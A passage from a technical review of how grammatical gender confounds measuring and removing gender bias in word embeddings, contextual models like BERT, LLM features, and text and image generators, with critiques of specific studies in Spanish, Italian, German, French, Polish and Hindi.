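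All ten scores rose, by an average of 0.24. Human and vector effect sizes are on different scales, so Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan check only whether the signs match. This test is easy to pass here because every human score is positive, so anything that raises the vector scores improves the match. Of the science scores after deletion, only the German one is statistically significant.

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan caution that the share of feminine words in each list affects whether the score rises or falls. Their humanities lists contain more masculine nouns than their science lists. In Spanish, all 18 science words are feminine, while the humanities list includes the masculine nouns *periodismo* (journalism), *baile* (dance) and *dibujo* (drawing). Grammatical gender therefore pulled the science words towards the female words, and removing it raised the score. If the science words had been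 mostly masculine, removing it would have lowered the score.

Removing grammatical gender can raise the effect size, d, even when the word lists are balanced. Suppose the stereotype contributes 0.05 to each science word and −0.05 to each humanities word, and grammar adds 0.10 to masculine nouns and subtracts 0.10 from feminine ones. With one noun of each gender per list, the science words score 0.15 and −0.05, the humanities words score 0.05 and −0.15, and d is 0.89. Without grammar, the scores are 0.05 and −0.05, and d is 2. The stereotype is the same, but d rises because WEAT divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which grammar had increased. A higher d after removal can therefore mean a cleaner measurement, but it does not show that grammar had been hiding a stronger stereotype.

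Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan offer a social explanation for the near-zero science scores in Spanish and Polish. Women made up 47% of scientists and engineers in Spain and 46% in Poland in 2021, compared with 21% to 39% in the other three countries. But Polish participants associated science with men more strongly than participants in any of the other four countries, so employment does not explain why the vectors' scores differ from people's associations.

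### Did deletion damage meaning?

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan used analogies such as "man is to woman as nephew is to niece", along with questions about capital cities, to check for lost meaning. Accuracy stayed at 62% in French and 82% in Spanish. It rose by one percentage point in German and Italian and from 54% to 57% in Polish.

This is weak evidence that semantic gender survived. The capital-city questions do not involve gender, and programs that solve analogies usually exclude the words in the question from the possible answers. Even if deletion had made *man* and *woman* identical, *woman* − *man* + *nephew* would equal *nephew*, and the nearest permitted word would probably still be *niece*. Measuring the distance between words such as *mother* and *father* before and after deletion would be more informative.

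Other checks suggested that the Polish vectors had improved. The correlation between their associations and human ratings of word pleasantness rose from 0.66 to 0.71. The expected association of flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones rose from 1.00 to 1.34. Both measures changed little in the other four languages.

The improvement may come from removing grammar, but an English experiment by Haghighatkhah and colleagues suggests another possible cause. They measured how well similarities between vectors matched human judgements:

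| Treatment of English GloVe vectors | Correlation with human judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 0.373 |
| One projection along the difference of averages | 0.385 |
| 35 rounds of classifier projections | 0.489 |
| One projection along the difference of averages, then 34 random ones | 0.478 |
| 35 random projections | 0.447 |

Most of the gain from repeated projection therefore came from dropping dimensions, regardless of what they contained. Repeated projection also changed 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words, compared with 8 for the single projection. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan did not try random projections, so their improvement in Polish could also have come from dropping dimensions.

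### Neutralising the context before training

Gonen and colleagues compared 529 pairs of nouns for things in Italian and German with their English translations. They split the pairs by whether the two nouns have the same grammatical gender and averaged the cosine similarities in each group. The English pairs show how much of the difference between the groups is due to meaning.

| Vectors | Italian, same gender | Italian, different gender | Gap | German, same gender | German, different gender | Gap |
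|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| After hard debiasing | 0.439 | 0.390 | 0.049 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| After neutralising the context | 0.434 | 0.421 | 0.013 | 0.478 | 0.435 | 0.043 |
| English translations | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

In Italian, the gap is 0.048 larger than in English. Hard debiasing set every noun's component on the pair direction to zero, but this closed only 16.67% of the excess. The components were small, as in English, so removing them brings *secolo* (century) and *zuppa* (soup) closer by only about 0.006. Nouns of the same gender move apart by about as much, so the gap cannot fall by much more than 0.01. The rest of the grammatical signal lies in other directions.

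Gonen and colleagues therefore removed gender from the context before training. Word2vec learns a vector for a target word by predicting the words around it, and a modified version can alter those context words without changing the targets. They tried either replacing context words with their dictionary forms or changing them all to one gender. If the target is *viaggio* (journey, masculine) and all context words become feminine, a neighbouring *lungo* (long) becomes *lunga*, the form already used beside *gita* (trip, feminine). *Lungo* and *lunga* still get separate vectors as targets, whereas McCurdy and Serbetçi lemmatised the whole text, which merges the two forms. Changing only the gender of context words also preserves their number and tense.

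Changing the context to feminine worked best in Italian and closed 91.67% of the excess gap. Lemmatising the context worked best in German and closed the entire excess gap. Nouns of different gender moved closer together, while nouns of the same gender moved only slightly apart. For example, among the ten nearest neighbours of *vaso* (jar, masculine), four feminine nouns, including *ciotola* (bowl) and *brocca* (pitcher), replaced masculine nouns that were less similar, such as *vassoio* (tray).

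The vectors also became slightly more useful. Agreement with human similarity judgements rose on both tests in both languages, for example from 0.548 to 0.577 on one Italian test. Accuracy in translating single words to and from English rose by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points.

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan applied the same similarity measure to their projected vectors. Deletion closed 61% of the excess gap in Italian, 53% in French, 40% in Spanish, 36% in Polish and 21% in German. They started from different vectors than Gonen and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Different tests can also give different results for the same vectors. In German, nouns had almost lost their association with male and female words, but most of the excess similarity between nouns of the same gender remained.

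### How gender leaked through the software

Context neutralisation depends on a morphological analyser, software or a lexicon that lists a word's dictionary form and grammatical features. With the analysers as they came, Gonen and colleagues closed only 35.42% of the excess gap in Italian and 12.12% in German by changing words to masculine. They traced the failures to several causes:

- **Separate dictionary forms.** The Italian analyser gave *delle* and *dei* (feminine and masculine plural forms of "of the") different dictionary forms, *della* and *del*. Lemmatising therefore preserved their gender, and changing the gender failed because the analyser did not link the two words. Gonen and colleagues paired such words by hand.
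- **Ambiguous dictionary forms.** *Usato* and *usata* (used) can both come from the verb *usare* or the adjective *usato*. If the software always picks the verb for one and the adjective for the other, the difference in gender survives. Choosing at random at each occurrence fixed this and improved Italian lemmatisation by 25%.
- **Rare readings.** German *eine* (a) is normally feminine, but the analyser also listed a rare masculine reading. When the software changed words to masculine, it left *eine* alone, and the word continued to mark feminine nouns.
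- **Unequal frequencies.** The masculine counterpart of *delle* can be *dei* or the less common *degli*, depending on the next sound. If every *delle* becomes *degli*, a frequent *degli* reveals that a noun was feminine. Gonen and colleagues chose the form whose frequency was closest to that of the original word.

Changing Italian to feminine probably worked better than changing it to masculine because it avoids much of this ambiguity. *Dei* and *degli* have only one feminine form, *delle*.

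Context neutralisation can also remove evidence of people's gender. The hand-made Italian list pairs *lui* (he) with *lei* (she), so changing the context to feminine turns *lui* into *lei*. Nouns such as *donna* (woman) are unchanged and still show that a sentence is about a woman, but the pronouns no longer indicate gender. Gonen and colleagues tested only nouns for things, so it is unclear how much of the stereotypes about people remains.

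### Choosing what to keep

Deleting grammatical gender is a reasonable choice for measuring stereotypes. Researchers can delete it from a copy of the vectors, measure bias in that copy, and use the original vectors for everything else. They should still balance masculine and feminine nouns across their word lists, because deletion may be incomplete. Deletion also suits tasks in which only meaning matters, such as finding words similar to *jar*.

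A program that writes Spanish or Hindi needs information about grammatical gender. *Bueno* and *buena* (good) differ in little else, so removing it thoroughly would make their vectors nearly identical, and a program that relied on those vectors could not choose the form that matches a noun. A program that adjusts the vectors during training might relearn the difference, but then the removal would have achieved little. Debiasing for programs that write these languages should target semantic gender and keep grammatical gender, as Zhou and colleagues do.

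Nouns for people limit how much grammatical gender can be removed, even when the aim is only to measure bias. Suppose 95% of masculine nouns for people refer to men and 5% to women, with the reverse for feminine nouns. Suppose a perfect method has removed grammatical gender and kept sex, so that nouns for men have the average vector m and nouns for women have the average vector f. The average masculine noun is then 0.95m + 0.05f and the average feminine noun is 0.05m + 0.95f. These averages differ by 0.9(m − f), so a linear classifier could still use sex to guess grammatical gender. Making them equal would require m = f, which would remove sex as well.

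*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that this conflict arises whenever two binary labels are associated. A method that equalises the averages for one label must either lose the linear signal for the other or leave some of the first label recoverable among items with the same value of the second. In the paper's experiment on vectors of face photographs, an erased attribute remained detectable among photographs with the same value of an associated attribute. Researchers who delete grammatical gender should therefore train on nouns for things, as Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan did, and not expect a classifier to fail on nouns for people.

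### What Hindi would need

Few researchers have tried any of this in Hindi. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation* (2021) notes how little work on bias exists for Indian languages and suggests scarce resources as a reason. The strategies differ considerably in what they require:

| Strategy | What it risks losing | What Hindi would need |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the gender direction and project along it | stereotypes that overlap with grammar stay in the vectors | gendered word pairs, nouns labelled by gender, and lists of the words to change |
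| Delete grammar by repeated projection | agreement, and any meaning that lies along the deleted directions | several thousand nouns for things, labelled by gender |
| Neutralise the context | evidence of people's sex from verbs and adjectives | a corrected morphological analyser, a large body of text and new training |
| Lemmatise the whole text | the same evidence, plus tense, number and separate vectors for inflected forms | a reliable lemmatiser, a large body of text and new training |

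Repeated projection is the easiest way to remove grammatical gender, because it works on existing vectors. Kirtane and Anand object that classifier methods need a gender-labelled dataset, but a dictionary that marks gender could supply most of the labels. Researchers would have to exclude nouns for people, such as *adhyapak* and *adhyapika* (male and female teacher). They would also need test pairs that are close in meaning but opposite in gender, such as *darwaza* (door, masculine) and *khidki* (window, feminine). Malik and colleagues' entity lists are not matched in this way.

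Neutralising the context would be harder in Hindi than in Italian and would lose more information. Because *veha* can mean "he" or "she", only the verb in *veha gayi* (she went) shows that the person is a woman. Changing every verb to one gender would remove that evidence, which Malik and colleagues consider worth keeping. A program could avoid this by changing only the words that agree with nouns for things, but it would have to work out which noun each verb or adjective agrees with.

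Some of the Italian problems would also occur here. The possessive marker has two masculine forms, *ka* and *ke*, but only one feminine form, *ki*, so changing everything to feminine would again be simpler than changing everything to masculine. A program that changed every *ki* to *ka* would also produce errors, because *ki* is the feminine past form of the verb "to do", whose masculine singular is *kiya*. FastText would be unsuitable for training because noun endings would put gender back into the vectors even if the context contained none.

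## Separating the two signals in contextual models

The methods described so far modify embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. A contextual model such as BERT starts with a stored vector for each word or piece of a word, then passes it through layers that add information from the rest of the sentence. By the last layer, the vector for *mesa* (table) in *la mesa blanca* (the white table) also reflects *la* and *blanca*.

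### What the sentence adds

A noun's vector can therefore get its grammatical gender from what the model learned about the noun in training or from the article beside it. These two sources are hard to tell apart because they almost always agree. Spanish *agua* (water) is a useful exception because it is feminine but takes the article *el* in the singular (*el agua fría*, the cold water). In French, the definite article shortens to *l'* before a vowel and no longer shows gender, as in *l'eau* (water, feminine) and *l'arbre* (tree, masculine).

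Context also lets researchers vary a person's sex without changing the grammar. *Persona* (person) is feminine whoever it describes, so *Juan es una persona amable* and *María es una persona amable* (Juan or María is a kind person) differ only in the name. The difference between the two vectors for *persona*, averaged over many names and sentences, should reflect semantic gender and very little grammar.

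This works only if the model carries the person's sex over to the noun, which it may not do reliably. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT model on a collection of books with about 26 million words. They estimated a gender direction from 60 pairs of gendered words, then measured job titles along it in 5,148 sentences such as *De vrouw is een loodgieter* (The woman is a plumber). The vectors matched the subject's sex far more often when the job fitted the stereotype for that sex. Job titles without a feminine ending tended to stay on the male side even when the subject was a woman. A model trained on more text might use the context better, and context may also shift the vectors along directions that Klein and colleagues did not measure.

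The amount of grammatical gender information in a model's vectors also varies by layer. In *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Schröter and Basirat (2025) studied mBERT, a 12-layer version of BERT trained on 104 languages. For nouns in seven languages, they measured how much each layer's vectors reduce a simple classifier's uncertainty about grammatical gender. This reduction generally grew up to layers 9 to 11 and fell slightly in the last layer. In Italian, where noun endings usually show the gender, the average score was 0.82 in the lower layers and 0.88 in the upper ones.

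Schröter and Basirat attribute the increase to meaning, which the upper layers represent more strongly than word form. But those layers also contain more information from the articles and adjectives in the sentence, which could produce the same increase within a language. Their results across languages are harder to explain this way, because a classifier trained on Arabic nouns predicted Italian gender well without any Italian articles in its training data.

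Removing a direction from a noun's vector in one layer may achieve little, because the vector of the noun's article still contains the gender and the next layer can copy it back to the noun. A correction would have to treat several layers, or also treat the words around the noun.

### Testing three estimators in Spanish and French

Xiao and Li applied the first step of Zhou and colleagues' method, estimating a grammatical-gender direction, to contextual vectors. They call this the first attempt to separate grammatical from semantic gender in contextual models. That may be true for languages with grammatical gender, but Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, had already separated factual gender from gender bias in English contextual vectors.

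Xiao and Li asked the language model GPT-5.3-mini for common nouns and filtered the results by hand, which left 5,988 Spanish and 5,998 French nouns for things. They placed each noun in ten short templates that describe it as mentioned or observed in a text, and also collected Wikipedia sentences containing it. They tested BETO, a Spanish version of BERT; CamemBERT, a similar model for French; and two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, in both languages. They took all vectors from the last layer. Schröter and Basirat found that this layer of mBERT holds slightly less gender information than the layers just below it.

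They estimated the grammatical-gender direction in three ways: by taking the difference between the average masculine and average feminine noun vectors, by training a linear support vector machine, and by using linear discriminant analysis. They removed each direction from the vectors and calculated two scores. Noun reduction is the share of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns that disappears. Occupation preservation is the share that remains of the gap between the masculine and feminine forms of 100 occupations per language, such as Spanish *actor* and *actriz*. They combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

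| Estimator | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| LDA | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

Xiao and Li conclude that the difference of averages isolates grammatical gender best. They suggest that averaging cancels the noise in individual nouns, whereas that noise can skew a classifier.

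### What the two scores measure

Xiao and Li define the scores in two ways that contradict each other. In one definition, they remove the grammatical-gender direction from each vector and then measure the vector along that same direction, which gives zero for every word. Under this definition, noun reduction would be 1 and occupation preservation 0 for all three estimators, which does not match the table.

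The published scores must therefore use the other definition, which measures the gap along a separate semantic axis. By the earlier calculation for the pair direction, removing the difference of averages closes the gap between masculine and feminine nouns exactly along any axis, so this estimator gets a perfect score on the nouns used to estimate it. Xiao and Li tested each direction on the fifth of the nouns they had left out, where the score is about 0.97. The overall figure of 0.930 is lower because it also averages in versions that give some nouns less weight.

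So the high score mainly shows that two large samples of nouns have similar averages, not that the direction contains only grammar. Dividing the nouns into kitchen words and legal words and removing the difference between their averages would close the gap between those groups just as well. The LDA score is more informative because it confirms in contextual vectors that LDA can leave much of the gap on the semantic axis, as expected from the geometry.

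Occupation preservation has a different problem in that its ideal score is not 1. *Actor* and *actriz* differ in grammatical gender as well as sex. If the semantic axis comes from Spanish words for men and women, as the method's description suggests, it also contains some grammatical gender, and removing that should narrow the gap between the two words.

Suppose the semantic axis has a semantic component of 0.921 and a grammatical component of 0.389, as in the earlier example based on Zhou and colleagues' vectors, and the two forms of an occupation differ by 1 in each kind of gender. Their gap along the axis is then 1.31. Removing grammatical gender perfectly would reduce the gap to 0.921, giving a preservation score of 0.70, while removing nothing would give a score of 1. LDA's preservation score of 0.869, the highest of the three, may only mean that it removed less.

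The occupation gap also reflects both people's sex, which debiasing should keep, and stereotypes, which it should remove. Xiao and Li's experiment tests how to estimate grammatical gender, but they do not then remove a semantic-gender direction and measure the effect on stereotypes, so it does not show whether the full correction reduces bias in contextual models.

One could test the direction independently of the formula that produced it by training a new classifier on the corrected vectors or by comparing nouns of the same gender with human ratings.

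### Templates, Wikipedia sentences and weights

Xiao and Li expected templates to give a purer direction than Wikipedia sentences, which reflect a noun's topic and the words that usually appear near it. They also tried giving less weight to nouns strongly associated with men or women, scaling the weights in two ways. The following table shows their results for the difference of averages, averaged over the six combinations of language and model. Each row for weighted nouns combines both scalings.

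| Sentences | Weighting | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | none | 0.975 | 0.807 | 0.882 |
| Templates | weighted | 0.932 | 0.824 | 0.873 |
| Wikipedia | none | 0.965 | 0.806 | 0.876 |
| Wikipedia | weighted | 0.888 | 0.834 | 0.858 |

Without weights, templates gave a higher noun reduction than Wikipedia in all six combinations, but by at most 0.016. On the harmonic mean, Xiao and Li's main measure, templates did better in three combinations and Wikipedia in the other three. Their results therefore do not agree with their conclusion that unweighted templates surpass every Wikipedia variant.

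The templates may also be a problem, because Xiao and Li adjusted the articles and other agreeing words to fit each noun. Masculine nouns may therefore appear beside *el* or *un* and feminine ones beside *la* or *una*. The direction could then largely reflect how these few words affect a neighbouring noun. Averaging over thousands of nouns would not cancel that effect, because the same words recur in every template.

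Templates without gendered words would show how much the gender direction depends on the words around a noun. Spanish *su* (his, her or their) has the same form before masculine and feminine singular nouns, as in *su libro* (book, masculine) and *su mesa* (table, feminine). If a direction computed from such sentences still separated masculine from feminine nouns in ordinary text, it would reflect gender that the model associates with the nouns themselves.

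Weighting lowered noun reduction and slightly raised occupation preservation. Xiao and Li interpret this as a trade-off, but the noun score disadvantages weighting because it measures the gap between the unweighted averages, which only the unweighted difference of averages is guaranteed to close.

The weights are also questionable because they depend on a noun's distance from zero on the semantic axis. If this axis also captures grammatical gender, a noun like *mesa* can score as female because it is grammatically feminine. The weighting would then discount nouns with a strong grammatical signal, which is the signal the direction is meant to capture.

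The experiments leave out Hindi and models that generate text. Xiao and Li acknowledge that Spanish and French are closely related and both have two genders. Hindi also has two genders, but its verbs often agree with a noun in gender, so a template would have to control more words.

### Gender features inside large language models

Researchers have also looked for grammatical gender in larger models without building a direction from lists of nouns. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, two models that generate text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector x as a sum of a few learned directions:

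x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each v is a direction called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. Most strengths are zero at any moment, which often makes the active features easier to interpret than the original coordinates.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise grammatical categories such as gender, number and tense in 23 languages, using vectors from the middle layer. For each language and category, they selected the 32 features that most influenced the classifier. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that inflect for it. Hindi is probably one of the 15, since Aya was trained on it.

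Switching off shared features tested whether the classifiers depend on them. For Llama, removing every feature shared by at least two languages reduced average accuracy across categories to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so a small set of features accounts for most of the effect.

They also changed a single gender feature while Llama translated sentences between English, French and German. This often switched the gender in the translation and rarely affected number or tense. But they sometimes had to set the feature far beyond its normal range, and the model could then produce nonsense such as endless repetition.

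A shared gender feature may encode semantic gender as well as grammatical gender. The grammatical labels in the data mark both *mujer* (woman) and *mesa* (table) as feminine, so a classifier can fit them without separating the two signals. English shows gender mainly in pronouns for people. If the same feature changes *he* to *she* in English and the grammatical gender of words in French, it carries both signals, as the pair direction does.

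One could check this by measuring the feature on French nouns for things and on English sentences about men and women. A feature that responds only to the French nouns could serve as a grammatical direction, and one that responds only to the English sentences could serve as a semantic direction. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that shared features could carry associations from one language into another, especially since nouns with the same meaning often differ in gender between languages.

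German articles provide evidence against a single, cleanly separated gender variable. *Der* is the masculine article for a subject and also the feminine article in the dative and genitive. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) studied six models with 109 million to 3.2 billion parameters. For each switch between articles, such as from *der* to *die* for a subject, they learned which changes to the model's weights would make the other article more likely.

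If the models chose articles by combining separate variables for gender and case, a change learned for one combination should not affect unrelated ones, but it often did. The weights that mattered most for different switches also overlapped substantially. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations between articles and contexts. This fits the concern about Xiao and Li's templates, because a direction learned from templates containing *el* and *la* could partly encode those words.

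Both findings can be true, because a model may have a general feature that helps it detect gender and still produce particular articles from memorised associations. Either way, erasing one direction may not remove everything the model uses to produce correct agreement.

*GRUFF* (2026), a study of German pronouns, reports that models match traditional pronouns to masculine and feminine nouns almost perfectly, even without an earlier sentence showing which pronoun to use. For newer gender-neutral noun forms, the models almost never choose a matching neopronoun such as *xier* unless the context has introduced it. A correction based on one masculine–feminine axis does not address this gap.

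### Grammar in tests of generated text

Most recent tests of bias examine the text a model generates or the probability it assigns to a sentence, rather than the geometry of its embeddings, but grammar can still affect the result. Klein and colleagues describe a German study by Bartl and others in which job titles with the feminine ending *-in* were more strongly associated with words for women in every profession, including those with equal numbers of men and women, so the score depended more on the ending than on any stereotype about the job.

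Xiao and Li raise a similar objection to *EuroGEST* (2025), a test of 16 gender stereotypes in English and 29 other European languages. They argue that its labels treat grammatical gender as if it were semantic gender. The objection is strongest for nouns whose gender is fixed. When an adjective describes a particular person, its masculine or feminine form usually shows that person's sex, so treating grammatical gender as semantic is reasonable in that case.

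*BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) compares the adjectives in generated stories about male and female characters. With Llama-3.1-8B, the adjectives differed more in Spanish, Russian and Arabic than in four languages without grammatical gender. With Qwen-3-8B, they differed by similar amounts in both groups of languages. If grammatical agreement alone caused the larger differences, they should have appeared with both models. However, the comparison includes only three languages with grammatical gender, and they differ from the other four in many other ways.

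How models describe things is a more direct test of whether grammatical gender affects meaning. In *What an Elegant Bridge*, Mihaylov and Shtedritski asked language models to describe nouns with adjectives in several languages, following the disputed psychological experiment on *key*. Xiao and Li's claim that adjectives reveal a noun's gender is based on their study, so the earlier objection about the nouns' meanings applies to it.

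### Grammatical gender in generated images

The grammar of a prompt can change who appears in a generated image. *Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 words whose grammatical gender conflicts with a stereotype, drawn from French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. For example, the French *une sentinelle* (a sentry) is feminine, but people tend to imagine a man.

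They inserted each word into four prompts asking for a picture of one person, and did the same with English and Chinese translations. Three image generators made four pictures per prompt, giving 28,800 images. Three other AI models judged whether each picture showed a man or a woman, and at least two had to agree. The results describe the generators as they were in April 2025.

With masculine words, the share of men averaged 74%, compared with 23% for the English translations. This reported increase of 51 percentage points matches the average across the 15 combinations of language and generator. With feminine words, the share of women rose only 3 points, from 35% to 38%. The paper's abstract gives the English share of women as 28%, but the detailed results average 35%.

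| Image generator | Masculine words: change in share of men | Feminine words: change in share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 Pro | +68 | +13 |
| Ideogram v3 | +54 | +10 |
| DALL-E 3 | +31 | −14 |

The 51 points cannot be attributed to grammar alone, because the same pattern could arise if generators processed the words less accurately outside English. Suppose a generator's output in the five languages did not depend on the words or their grammar, and it drew men 68% of the time. The share of men for masculine words would rise by 45 points, because the English words have female stereotypes and produce men only 23% of the time. The share of women for feminine words would fall by 3 points. Both changes are fairly close to the real ones.

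Comparing masculine with feminine words in the same languages gives better evidence. Men appeared in 74% of the pictures for masculine words and 62% for feminine ones. The stereotypes should have pushed these figures in the opposite direction, so the 12-point difference suggests that grammar has an effect. The effect could be larger if the stereotypes partly offset it.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because the two lists cover different subjects. Almost half the feminine words concern occupations and another 30% concern power, while more than half the masculine words concern personal traits. Saeed and colleagues repeated their analysis within each subject and still found large increases for masculine words. This partly controls for the difference in subject, but it doesn't show whether the generators interpreted the words correctly.

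Some of the items are also unsuitable. The masculine list includes *un starlette* and *un grisette*, although both French nouns are feminine, and a generator could interpret the wrong article as specifying a man. It also includes Spanish *perfume* and *ballet*, which do not name people. The English glosses for other masculine words include "intellectual women" and "young girl". If the English prompts used these phrases, they specified women, which would make the English share of men too low and the increase too large.

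In German, one of the four prompts contains *seine* (his) or *ihre* (her), depending on the noun's grammatical gender. These words can reveal a person's sex to the generator even if the noun does not.

A cleaner test would compare nouns that mean nearly the same thing and can refer to a person of any gender. Spanish *una persona* (a person, feminine) and *un individuo* (an individual, masculine) could appear in otherwise identical prompts, with *su* in place of any gendered possessive. Because the prompts would share a language and neither noun has a strong stereotype, a consistent difference in the pictures would be much easier to attribute to grammatical gender.
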